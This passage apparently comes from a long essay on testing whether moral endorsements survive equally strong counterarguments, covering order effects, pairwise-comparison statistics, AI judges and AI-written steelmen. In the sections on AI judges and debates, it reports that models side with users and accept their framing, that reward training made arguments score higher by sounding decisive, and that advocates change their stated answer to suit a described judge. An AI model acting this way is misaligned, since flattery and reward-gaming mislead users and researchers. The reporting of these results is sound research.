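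In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) gave people problems of this kind and let some of them see the opposing wording or discuss the problem with people who had read it. Both reduced the effect of the wording and often eliminated it. Some participants may have noticed that the two versions described the same outcomes. Others may have been swayed by both "save" and "die" and ended up in between. If so, they would look consistent as a group without understanding the problem any better.

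Some opinions hardly respond to frames. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum campaign on immigration. Voters reacted to frames and party cues by moving closer to the position of the party they already supported, whichever side the message favored. They had presumably heard the arguments many times. When a moral question is this familiar and partisan, an endorsement that survives a counterargument may reflect party loyalty, and the exchange will have tested very little.

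### Opposing messages a week apart

The experiments so far mostly put the two sides next to each other. Outside the laboratory, Ruth might ask a chatbot about the laptop on Monday and hear her sister defend the uncle the following weekend. Miller and Campbell (1959) showed how much such gaps can matter in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*. They rearranged the record of a lawsuit over a faulty vaporiser into two blocks, one with all the material for the plaintiff and the other with all the material for the defendant. Half the participants got the plaintiff's case first.

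When a week passed between the blocks and participants gave their opinion straight after the second, they favoured the side they had heard last (a recency effect). When the blocks came back to back and participants gave their opinion a week later, they favoured the side they had heard first (a primacy effect). With no delay at either point, or a week's delay at both, order made no clear difference.

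Forgetting explains the recency effect well. Suppose each side moves opinion by 10 points and loses half its effect every week. If people hear both sides on the same day, the effects cancel. If they hear the second side a week later, the first has only 5 points of effect left, so opinion ends up 5 points toward the second side. Forgetting doesn't explain the primacy effect as easily, because two messages heard together should fade at the same rate. Perhaps people interpret the second message in light of the first, or pay less attention once they think they know what the dispute is about.

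In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) tested how the timing of competing frames affects opinion. In one of their two experiments, 1,302 people gave their views on the Patriot Act, the American law that expanded surveillance after the September 2001 attacks, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. One frame stressed the fight against terrorism and the other stressed civil liberties. When people received both together, the frames cancelled each other out, as in the earlier work. When days or weeks passed between them, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the first had faded.

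So the same two messages can produce agreement or disagreement depending on the calendar. The result from Lumsdaine and Janis's study of Soviet bombs looks less mysterious in this light. The effect of their one-sided programme nearly vanished when the students heard the opposite case a week later, and part of the reason may have been that they had forgotten much of the first programme. (Judges of AI debates can also favour the second speaker, even without a gap.)

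But some people resisted the latest message, and Chong and Druckman traced the difference to how people had processed the earlier one. Some people form an opinion as they read, update it with each new point, and remember it even after they have forgotten the points. Psychologists call this online processing. Others read without judging and, when asked for their opinion, form one from whatever they can remember. This is called memory-based processing, and it favours recent material because that is easier to recall.

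The researchers produced both kinds of processing by giving people different tasks. Some participants rated how far each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, which made them form an opinion as they read. Others rated how dynamic the language was, which kept their attention on the wording. The first group held on to their opinions and gave more weight to earlier messages, while the second sided with the latest one.

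Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) found something similar without any gap between the messages. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, they had students read opposing messages on topics such as compulsory exams before graduation. Students who expected the policy to affect them gave more weight to the message they read first, while the others gave more weight to the second. People who think hard about an argument seem to form firmer opinions, which shape how they receive the reply.

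This makes surviving endorsement hard to measure. To know whether Ruth's endorsement survives, a researcher has to ask for it before she hears the uncle's case. But the question makes her settle on an opinion, much as the rating task did, and she may then defend an opinion she would otherwise have let fade. Some endorsements might therefore survive because the researcher asked about them. The simplest check is to skip the first question for a random half of the participants and see whether the final answers differ between the two groups.

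In *Counterframing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman studied replies to a frame that had already influenced people's opinions. A reply's effect depended on how strong those opinions were, when the reply came, and how often people heard it. A later, repeated reply could be very effective if the opinions were weak, but repetition could be counterproductive if they were strong.

People also choose what to read, but most of these experiments did not let them. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, studied health care opinions over several weeks and let some participants choose their own information. These participants kept the opinion they had formed after the first frame and rejected later frames, and the first frame's effect no longer faded. The result was about the same as if the researchers had repeated the first frame several times.

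Chatbot users are more like these participants than like people in a laboratory, because they decide what to ask next. If Ruth has just been persuaded to support the online sale, she might ask how to break the news to her uncle, and the answer will probably not revisit whether she should go ahead with the sale. She could keep supporting it for months without seeing a good counterargument, though she might change her mind within five minutes in a study that required her to read her uncle's case.

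Random ordering solves only part of the timing problem. If half the readers read the uncle's advocate last and half read the seller's advocate last, recency will push the two halves in opposite directions and the effects will cancel out in the average, but individual answers will still depend on the order. If the recency effect is strong, nearly everyone could agree with the advocate they read last, and the average would still show an even split.

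### Back to one's values, or back to the start

Sniderman and Theriault thought that competing frames bring people back to their values. A less flattering explanation is that the two frames offset each other, so people stay where they began. Both accounts predict that matched frames will leave average opinion unchanged, so deciding between them requires looking at how particular kinds of people answer.

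In the table below, 100 people answer the question about the hate group under each condition. Weeks earlier, half of them had said that freedom mattered more to them than safety, and half had said the opposite. The totals for a single frame match the 85 and 45 percent that Sniderman and Theriault found, and all the other figures are invented.

| What people read | Supporters among the 50 who put freedom first | Supporters among the 50 who put safety first | Total |
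|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Free-speech frame | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Public-safety frame | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Both, if the pressures offset | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Both, if people return to their values | 48 | 17 | 65 |

In the last two rows, 65 people support the rally, the same number as if they had read nothing. If the opposing pressures offset each other, people's values predict their answers as poorly as before, with only 5 more supporters in one group than in the other. If people return to their values, the difference is 31. In that case, some of those who first answered without thinking about their values have changed their minds, but the total is the same because equal numbers happen to have switched in each direction.

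Ruth would not be a useful participant in such a study because her first answer already fit her values. She first thought that a promise to family settles the matter, so if the uncle's advocate wins her back, she returns to both her values and her starting point. The useful participants are those whose first answer did not fit their values. Someone who cares a great deal about promises might first say that the seller can take the $300, perhaps because the sum seems trivial. If she sides with the uncle after hearing both advocates, she has moved towards her values. If she goes back to her first answer, the two arguments have probably cancelled each other out.

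To find such people, researchers need to measure values before anyone reads an argument, because the arguments may change what people say about their values. They should preferably do this in a separate session and with different cases, such as whether someone who has promised to look after a neighbour's dog may back out for a paid job. They also need a control group that reads nothing, and they need each person's answers before and after the exchange as well as the group averages. They should look at the whole spread of answers too, because a confused reader may choose the middle of the scale, which would also leave the average unchanged.

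The existing results support both accounts. In Sniderman and Theriault's experiments, values predicted opinions better when people saw both frames, which is hard to explain if the frames merely offset each other. However, the order effects in the 2010 experiments are hard to reconcile with a return to values. If the second message had reminded people of what they cared about, it should have done so whether it came the same day or a week later, but after a week's gap most people moved towards whichever message they had read last.

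Both things probably happen, to different people and on different issues. A hate-group rally engages values that many people have held for years and can fall back on. Few people have a settled view about whether limits on building are worth higher housing prices, so most have less to fall back on. The laptop dilemma is probably in between, because nearly everyone has a view about keeping promises but few have worked out how much money should release them from one.

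Another way to tell the accounts apart is to make one side more forceful without giving it new reasons, for instance by repeating the same point or having one advocate sound much more certain. Adding a better reason would not work, because a thoughtful reader should respond to it under either account. Readers who have gone back to their own values should mostly ignore the added force, whereas readers held in place by two equal pressures should move towards the more forceful side. The urban growth experiments give a partial answer, since repetition mattered less there than the strength of the argument. Nobody seems to have tried this with confident and hesitant AI advocates that give the same reasons.

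## What "equally strong" means and how to measure it

A researcher who wants to give Ruth an equally strong case for the uncle has to decide how the two cases should be equal. They could have equal merit, equal persuasive effect, or equal advocacy, where equally able advocates put in the same effort and have the same information, length and number of turns. Two cases can match in one of these respects and differ greatly in the others, and the choice affects what the researcher can conclude if Ruth's endorsement survives the opposing case.

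### Merit, persuasive effect and advocacy

Equal merit seems like the fairest standard. If the case for the online sale and the case for the uncle are equally good, a rational reader with no prior view should suspend judgment, and a reader who already leans one way should lean that way just as strongly afterward.

Suppose the case for the sale triples a reader's odds that the seller may take the online offer, and the uncle's case divides those odds by three. A reader who starts out 40 percent confident that the seller may take it rises to 67 percent after the case for the sale and returns to 40 after the uncle's. A reader who starts at 60 percent rises to 82 and returns to 60. Both endorse the sale after hearing the case for it, but only the reader who favoured it from the start still does after hearing both sides. They heard the same arguments, so they end up disagreeing only because they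 started with different beliefs.

Matching arguments on merit also requires knowing how good each one is, and a researcher who knew that would have little need to survey a hundred readers. If one of the verdicts is right, its best defence probably has more merit than the other's. The researcher could then make the two sides equal in merit only by leaving out good reasons.

Equal persuasive effect is easier to check because it depends only on how people respond. Suppose average support for the sale starts at 40 on a 100-point scale. Hearing only the case for the sale raises it to 52, and hearing only the uncle's case lowers it to 28. If the two effects add up, people who hear both will average 40 again. The researcher guaranteed that result by choosing arguments with equal and opposite effects, so it isn't evidence about promises or laptops.

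Worse, the researcher may have had to weaken the better side. If the uncle's best case lowers support by 20 points because it is a better case, the researcher would have to bring the effect down to 12 by cutting something, such as the fact that the uncle had stopped looking for a laptop. The average would then be uninformative, though individual answers would still be useful, since some readers would change their minds and others wouldn't. The match would also hold only for the people who took part in the pretest, so arguments matched using students might have very different effects on their grandparents.

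With equal advocacy, the same model might write both cases from the same facts, with the same instructions and a 150-word limit, and nobody adjusts the arguments to get a particular result. If readers then prefer one side, that side could have more merit, or it could just be easier to make appealing. An extra $100 is easy to picture, but the uncle's advocate has to explain why a promise means little if a better offer is enough to break it, which takes more thought to follow.

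A simple model keeps these influences apart. Take the natural logarithm of the odds that a reader prefers the sale, and suppose that it is a sum of three gaps between the sides:

log-odds = merit gap + appeal gap + skill gap

Here "appeal" means whatever makes a side attractive for reasons unrelated to merit, and "skill" means the advocates' ability, information and effort. When advocacy is equal, the skill gap is zero. If 60 percent of readers then prefer the sale, the log-odds are 0.41, so the merit and appeal gaps must add up to 0.41. The sale might have a merit advantage of 0.41 and no appeal advantage. But it might instead have an appeal advantage of 0.61 and a merit disadvantage of 0.20, in which case the uncle had the better argument even though most readers preferred the sale.

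That is a serious limitation, but researchers can verify equal advocacy without asking anyone how the arguments felt. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argues that researchers should define messages by their own features and not by their effects on the audience. If one message is longer than another, it is still longer when participants don't notice. But researchers often define a strong fear appeal as one that frightens people, which makes it hard to learn which features of the message cause the fear. Similarly, if researchers call an argument "strong" because it persuaded people, its success can't be evidence that people respond to good arguments.

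### Ratings and changes of opinion

Researchers who match advocacy will still want to know how persuasive the two cases are. The easiest method is to ask people how convincing each one seems, as Chong and Druckman did when they chose their frames. In 2007, Dillard, Weber and Vail pooled 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* and found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. They took this as support for using ratings to test messages in advance.

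O'Keefe disagrees because these correlations compare people, while the question is about messages. Suppose three readers rate the case for the sale at 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and move 2, 4 and 6 points towards it. Three other readers rate the uncle's case at 3, 5 and 7, and move 4, 6 and 8 points towards it. Across all six readers, those who gave higher ratings tended to move further (the correlation is 0.66). Yet the case for the sale has the higher average rating, 6 against 5, and the smaller average effect, 4 points against 6. A researcher who went by the ratings would wrongly pick the case for the sale as the stronger argument.

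In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, O'Keefe found that ratings identified the more persuasive message in 58 percent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. Two arguments with equal ratings may therefore have quite different effects.

The direct method is to measure people's opinions before and after they read a single argument. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) uses data of this kind from an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Participants said how much they agreed with a claim, for example that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, then read an argument for it and answered again. A control group showed how much answers shifted for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument. The experiment found that the company's Claude 3 Opus and human writers were about equally persuasive.

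Carrasco-Farré found that the model's arguments had more complex grammar and vocabulary than the human arguments and used more moral language, but did not differ significantly in emotional tone. So two arguments can have the same persuasive effect for different reasons, and they might not be equally persuasive to readers who dislike long sentences or distrust moral language.

Measuring shifts also takes many people, because differences between messages are usually small. The typical difference in the studies that O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed was a correlation of about 0.10, or a fifth of a standard deviation. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small requires roughly 390 readers for each argument. With 50 readers for each, most pairs of arguments would appear equal.

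### Comparing two arguments directly

Readers can also see both arguments and choose the better one. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a model that turns such choices into a scale. It gives each argument a strength, here a for argument A and b for argument B, and the chance that A wins a comparison is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Each argument's chance of winning depends only on the gap between a and b. A gap of 0 gives each argument a 50 percent chance, and a gap of 1 gives the stronger argument a 73 percent chance. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, so if A wins 55 percent of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

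The scale lets researchers estimate the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, each gap is about 0.41. The gap between A and C should be about 0.81, so A should beat C about 69 percent of the time. Researchers can therefore choose among many drafts without having readers compare every pair.

But the comparisons need to link the two sides. If readers compare drafts for the sale only with each other, and do the same with drafts for the uncle, the model can rank the drafts on each side but can't place the two rankings on one scale. The best case for the sale might be far stronger than the best case for the uncle, and the data wouldn't show it. Readers therefore have to compare some arguments for opposite verdicts, and their own opinion of the verdicts is likely to affect those choices.

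Bradley and Terry's model has no place for readers who find two arguments equally good. In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended it by adding a number ν (the Greek letter nu), which is greater than 1 and reflects how readily people declare a tie:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + νe^b)

The chance that B wins has the same form with a and b exchanged, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If ν is 1.5 and the arguments are equally strong, each wins 40 percent of the time and 20 percent of comparisons are ties. If A is stronger by 0.20, it wins 45 percent, B wins 35 percent, and ties still make up 20 percent. The number of ties is therefore a poor guide to whether the arguments are equally strong. It depends largely on how willing readers are to choose, so researchers need to look at how the wins divide between A and B.

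### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Imagine that 50 readers compare the two laptop cases, and 29 judge the case for the sale stronger while 21 choose the uncle's case. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.32), but that doesn't show that the arguments are equally strong. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of readers who would choose the case for the sale runs from about 44 to 71 percent. The study is too small to rule out either that the uncle's case is slightly stronger or that more than two-thirds of readers would choose the case for the sale.

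An ordinary significance test assumes that the arguments are equally strong and looks for evidence that they aren't. Small studies rarely find such evidence, so the less data researchers collect, the more easily they can claim a match. An equivalence test instead assumes that the arguments differ by more than some margin, and researchers have to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption.

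The researcher chooses a margin, for example a win rate between 45 and 55 percent, which corresponds to a strength gap of at most 0.20. She then runs two tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out a win rate of 45 percent or less and one to rule out 55 percent or more. Passing both tests is equivalent to having a 90 percent confidence interval entirely between 45 and 55 percent.

If the true win rate is exactly 50 percent, the number of independent comparisons needed for an 80 percent chance of passing is

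n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 860

The 0.25 is the variance of a single fair coin toss, and 0.05 is the margin. The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, and the 1.282 allows a 10 percent chance of missing at each end, or 20 percent in all. With 860 comparisons, the case for the sale would have to win between 412 and 448 of them. A margin from 40 to 60 percent would need only about 215 comparisons, but the researcher would then call two arguments equal when one might win almost three times in five.

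These figures are optimistic because they assume the two arguments are exactly equal, and real arguments hardly ever are. If the true win rate is 52 percent, which is well inside the margin, 860 comparisons give only about a 54 percent chance of passing. The comparisons also have to be independent, and several choices by the same reader usually aren't. If each reader makes ten choices, and those choices have a correlation of 0.1, the researcher needs 1.9 times as many comparisons, or about 1,630.

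All this establishes a match for one pair of arguments. A study with 20 dilemmas would need more than 17,000 independent comparisons to do the same for every pair. Most researchers couldn't pay people to make that many and may be tempted to use a language model instead.

### AI judges and close pairs

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports how well this works. The researchers gave 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments to two versions of Google's Gemma 4 model, a small one (4B) and a larger one (31B). Each pair dealt with one of 15 topics, and crowd workers had already scored every argument for quality. The models saw each pair in both orders. If a model preferred the same argument both times, the researchers counted the pair as resolved and checked whether the model had picked the one with the higher crowd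 score.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the crowd on near-ties | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Agreement where the crowd's preference was clearest | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Agreement on all resolved pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Pairs left unresolved | 33.5% | 10.7% |

The near-ties were pairs whose crowd scores differed by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the clearest pairs differed by more than 0.75. Both models were excellent at picking the stronger argument in the clearest pairs but little better than chance in the near-ties. Researchers matching arguments can spot obvious mismatches without help, so AI judges are least reliable on the close pairs for which researchers most need them.

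The models may be better judges than these results suggest. The crowd's own preference is weakest on near-ties, so the argument with the higher score may have got it partly by luck, and even a perfect judge might disagree with such scores fairly often. The larger model also agreed with three experts on another set of arguments about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But whether the disagreement comes from the models or the crowd scores, a model's preference between two close arguments is weak evidence of which one people would find stronger.

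The larger model's main advantage was that the order of the arguments affected it less. On near-ties, it changed its preference in 16.6 percent of pairs when the researchers swapped the arguments, compared with 35.1 percent for the small model. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treated these changes as ties when they trained the small model, using the Rao-Kupper formula. That was reasonable for training, but the changes aren't good evidence that two arguments are equally strong, because a judge that always prefers the first argument will change its preference after every swap, however unequal the arguments are.

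A poor judge can also make an equivalence test easier to pass. A judge that chose at random would pick each argument about half the time, and after enough comparisons the confidence interval would fit between 45 and 55 percent for any pair. Running the same model 860 times doesn't solve this, because the runs only measure one judge's preference more precisely. Before relying on a model as the judge, a researcher should check that it can detect a known difference of about the size she wants to rule out, for example between two arguments where 60 percent of people preferred one and 40 percent the other.

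### Training a model to argue well

An AI judge's ratings of arguments would be useful if they were at least a rough guide to merit. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested something close to this by rewarding the small model for arguing well and checking whether its moral judgment improved. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties in each. The model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism. It wrote eight answers each time, compared them in pairs for argument quality, and learned to write more like the winners.

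After training, the model's verdicts were more consistent. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 percent of cases, down from 14.3 percent. But its moral judgment did not improve. When users asked for advice about a personal conflict, it sided with them about as often as before (44.0 percent, compared with 45.3). It accepted the user's framing of the problem more often, and its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

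It also used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "although" less often. The reward favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature the researchers measured, so an argument can score higher on "quality" partly because it sounds decisive.

The researchers tested one small model and trained it only once in each version of the experiment. Picking the moral of a fable is also rather different from deciding what to do about a promise. Still, the result suggests that a model asked to select the strongest case for each side may not select the one with the most merit, even if its choices are consistent. This model became more consistent without judging any better.

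### What court cases show about skill and belief

A judge may also favour an argument because of who wrote it or because it already agrees with the conclusion. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which extends a paper first released in April 2026, separated these influences in a study of legal disputes. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, so competent lawyers had disagreed about the right answer. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Suttle and Lillis then paired arguments by different advocates at random and had 20 AI judges decide who should win. (Some of the judges were the same model with more or less time to reason.)

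Advocates were assigned sides at random, so none should have had better cases on average. An advocate who won much more than half the time must therefore have argued better, or at least in a way the judges liked. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 percent of cases, depending on the judge. Those win rates correspond to gaps of about 0.5 and 2.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and even the smaller gap is more than twice the 0.20 allowed in the equivalence test above. A researcher who takes the case for the sale from one model and the uncle's case from another could easily create a bigger difference than the one she hopes to measure.

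Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates argue against copies of themselves, and gave one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups (two advocates, each before four judges). Its win rates ranged from 51 to 68 percent, and only one was statistically significant by itself. Legal content therefore seems to have played some part in the advocates' skill, which is a good reason to give both sides the same information. Suttle and Lillis say they can't measure how much content contributed compared with rhetorical form.

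Depending on the judge, one party also won significantly more often than the other in 40 to 93 percent of cases, whichever advocates represented it. Randomising the advocates had removed any lasting advantage in skill, so the difference must have come from something else. The party may have had the better case, or one that was easier to make appealing, or the judge may have favoured that outcome before reading any arguments. The study cannot separate these explanations, and neither can a study of moral arguments that relies on equal advocacy alone.

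Researchers can partly correct for judges' beliefs by asking for their views beforehand and using equal numbers from each camp. Suppose that people who already favour the online sale choose the argument for it 65 percent of the time, and people who favour the uncle choose it 45 percent of the time. Those rates correspond to gaps of 0.62 and −0.20. The average gap is 0.21, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55 percent. This estimates how often a judge with no prior view would choose the argument for the online sale, assuming that belief sways both camps equally, which may not be true.

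A judge with no strong preference isn't necessarily fair either. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, set to do as little reasoning as possible, was among the judges least affected by the skill of the advocates, but it changed its decision 58 percent of the time when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties. In another test, they had judges decide a case without hearing any arguments and then showed them only an argument for the opposite result. GPT-5-nano switched sides in 82 percent of those trials. It apparently couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones, so the two sides' arguments cancelled out.

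The same comparison is a reason to be cautious about measuring each argument alone. Several small models were very easy to shift with one side's argument but hard to shift when given both. If people respond at all similarly, two arguments that cause equal shifts separately may not be equally strong when presented together.

Asking human experts doesn't easily settle which argument is stronger. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same party was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.116, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges tended to, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the AI judges consistently found it least persuasive.

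Two graduates are a very small panel, and experienced judges might agree more. But the AI judges may have been responding to something that these readers did not care about. Two arguments that an AI judge rates as equally strong might therefore not seem equally strong to Ruth, whose opinion the study is meant to measure.

### Style and length

People respond to style too. In an earlier experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, participants read answers to moral questions by university students and by GPT-4, and rated GPT-4's as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) attributes these higher ratings to GPT-4's style. If that is right, a polished case for the sale could beat a plainly written case for the uncle that gave better reasons.

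Length is easier to control, but telling a judge to ignore it isn't enough. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried this, and their AI judge still preferred longer answers. They then subtracted points from answers that were long relative to others in the same group. This removed the preference, but the average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words during training, because the penalty had no effect when all the answers in a group got longer together. For a pair of moral arguments, a fixed word limit is simpler and safer.

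Advocates held to the same word limit can still make different numbers of points. In the legal study, the advocate who made fewer points won more than 55 percent of the time when the judge was either of two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Alibaba's small Qwen3 models favored the advocate who made more points, by about the same margin. Because the direction depends on the judge, no single correction for the number of points will work for every judge.

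A researcher can measure the effect of style by writing the same reasons in two styles and having readers compare them. Suppose a polished version of the case for the sale beats a plain version 62 percent of the time. Style alone then produces a gap of 0.49. If the polished version also beats a plainly written case for the uncle 60 percent of the time, a gap of 0.41, style could explain that entire gap.

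Giving both sides the same style can also be unfair, because wording that looks like a matter of style is sometimes part of the argument. A ban on moral language would hardly affect the case for the sale, which can rely on the price. But it would stop the uncle's advocate from talking about trust or keeping one's word, and those are his reasons.

For a study like Ruth's, I would match how the two cases are argued and measure any remaining difference in strength. One model would write both cases from the same facts and to the same length. Readers from both camps would then compare them in both orders, and the researcher would report the strength gap with its confidence interval, along with the shift each case causes alone. If the case for the sale is ahead by 0.41, she should publish that figure and leave the arguments as they are, since part of the gap may exist because the sale has the better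 case.

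## Producing the opposing argument with an AI model

In most studies of this kind, an AI model will write the opposing argument. Its task is to produce a steelman, the strongest version of a position that its capable defenders would accept as their own. A steelman is the opposite of a straw man, a weak version of a view that is easy to refute.

A case can be strong without being a steelman. A model might argue that the seller should keep the promise because a relative who gets a $100 favour will probably return a bigger one. Many readers might find this convincing, but people who believe in keeping promises would say it misses their point, because it would let the seller break a promise to an uncle who never returns favours. Those people would all agree that "a promise is a promise", but that gives a doubter nothing to think about. A better argument on both counts is that a promise to sell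 at $200 is useful to the uncle only if it holds when someone offers more.

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test, in which people try to state their opponents' view so well that readers can't tell them from real supporters. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets this standard for the company's models. A model could pass the test without producing a steelman, because many real supporters argue badly and a perfect imitation of them would too.

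Models seem able to reproduce the standard moral arguments. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories and asked twelve models to supply either the missing conclusion or the missing premises. The models scored only 0.39 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both omissions and surplus claims. But much of the shortfall came from the format. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for raised its score on the missing-premise questions from 0.51 to 0.66. In a follow-up with five models, removing the source passage barely lowered scores and often raised them, so the models were apparently relying on what they had learned in training. But the uncle's laptop is a new case, and Kierans and colleagues caution that reconstructing a known argument doesn't show that a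 model can apply a theory to a new case.

### Four possible authors

The easiest way to get the opposing argument is to ask the model that has just written the case for the sale, in the same conversation. The two arguments are then barely independent, because the first is still in the model's context and influences what it writes next. The model may therefore choose an objection that does little to weaken the case for the sale.

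A separate copy of the model, started in a new conversation, doesn't have this problem because it has never seen the case for the sale. But it has the same training, and if that training has left the model unable to produce the point about better offers, more copies won't produce it either. If the point instead turns up in one draft out of ten, ten copies writing one draft each have a 65 percent chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

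A model from another developer can sometimes write an argument that the first model refuses to write. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused two veterinary questions every time, however the researchers worded them, while GPT-5.6-Luna answered both, so a researcher who needed arguments on those questions could switch models.

But developers train their models on much of the same public text, and the models can have similar moral leanings. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested four models from three developers on moral scenarios. When obeying the law conflicted with keeping a promise, the models consistently favored obeying the law. Using a second company's model to argue for the opposing position may therefore change the style of the argument without adding a model that favors that position.

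Only a human defender reliably does that. John Stuart Mill thought people should hear arguments from those who believe them. Someone who has been let down by a relative may know something about broken promises that no model would write. But people also have shared blind spots. Philosophers may overlook what any market trader knows about backing out of a sale, and twenty students from one university may all treat family promises casually.

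The bigger difficulty is that an AI may write more persuasively than a person. AI out-persuaded elite debaters on UK policy, so a human-written case for the uncle could lose to an AI-written case for the sale just because of who wrote each one. A sensible compromise is to collect reasons from human defenders of both verdicts and have one model write both cases from them. The model may still turn an unusual reason into a familiar one, so the defenders should read the result.

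### When models argue for what they favour

A model that writes both cases may favour one of them. Carro and colleagues examined whether this matters. They began with 300 questions, of which 250 were scenarios from two existing collections and 50 were contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to take a clear position on each question five times, and then on a paraphrased version. They dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. In this study, a model's "belief" is the answer it kept giving, whatever the cause.

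Every pair of models then debated every question. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which side was right. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had given beforehand. The same was true in consultancy, where an AI advocate answers the judge's questions without an opponent.

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare the arguments each model had written for and against its own belief, without telling GPT-5-chat which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, though they also attacked the opponent more. The models still won more often when they argued for their beliefs.

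Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. The choice of questions may explain more. One was whether a judge should take a bribe, and another was whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have. Keeping only the questions that every model answered consistently probably favoured easy ones like these. A model arguing against its belief would then often have been defending something like taking the bribe, a hard position to argue that calls for more evidence and more attacks on the other side.

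The judge's decisions fit this explanation. In the debates where both models wrote at the same time, each model in a pair argued each side in turn, so each answer would have won about half the time if only skill had mattered. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same answer in 84.5 percent of the trials on an average question. Carro and colleagues attribute this largely to the judge's prior beliefs, but some answers may just have been easier to defend. The experiment can't show that favouring a side makes a model argue better for it, because the side the models favoured was often more likely to win whichever model argued for it.

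The split between winning and quality still makes arguments hard to match. Suppose the model writing for Ruth favours the uncle. This is quite likely, since the models in the study thought that someone who had promised to drive his brother home from hospital should do so and miss a concert. The model's case for the sale might then be rated higher in quality while its case for the uncle wins more debates. A researcher matching the two on rated quality would cut evidence from the case for the sale, which was already losing, while one matching them on wins would strengthen it further. Because these corrections conflict, there is good reason to make neither and to publish both measures.

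Before some of the study's debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge to a model and then let it choose a side. They designed the description to clash with the model's belief, for example by describing someone vindictive who approved of vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their own answer for the one this judge would like, but they rarely abandoned it when they were given no description. The researcher should therefore assign the sides and tell the advocates nothing about Ruth.

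### The advantage of speaking second

In half of the debates, the models took turns. The second debater could read and answer the first one's latest argument before the judge read it, and also had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, so with an unbiased judge the second debater would have won about 145, and would rarely have won more than 162 by chance. The second debater won significantly more than half of the debates in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the six.

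Reversing the order of the texts, the usual remedy for order effects, doesn't work here because the second debater's text replies to the first's and wouldn't make sense if read first. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem with simultaneous debates, in which both models write each turn having seen only the earlier rounds. Neither can answer the other's newest argument, so the judge can read the two in either order. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge both orders and averaged the results.

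No human judged any of these debates, which Carro and colleagues list as a limitation. People may favour the second speaker more or less than Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Simultaneous turns are still worth using, since they require nothing extra and prevent one side from getting an additional chance to reply, as happens in a sequential debate.

### Equal scores for both sides

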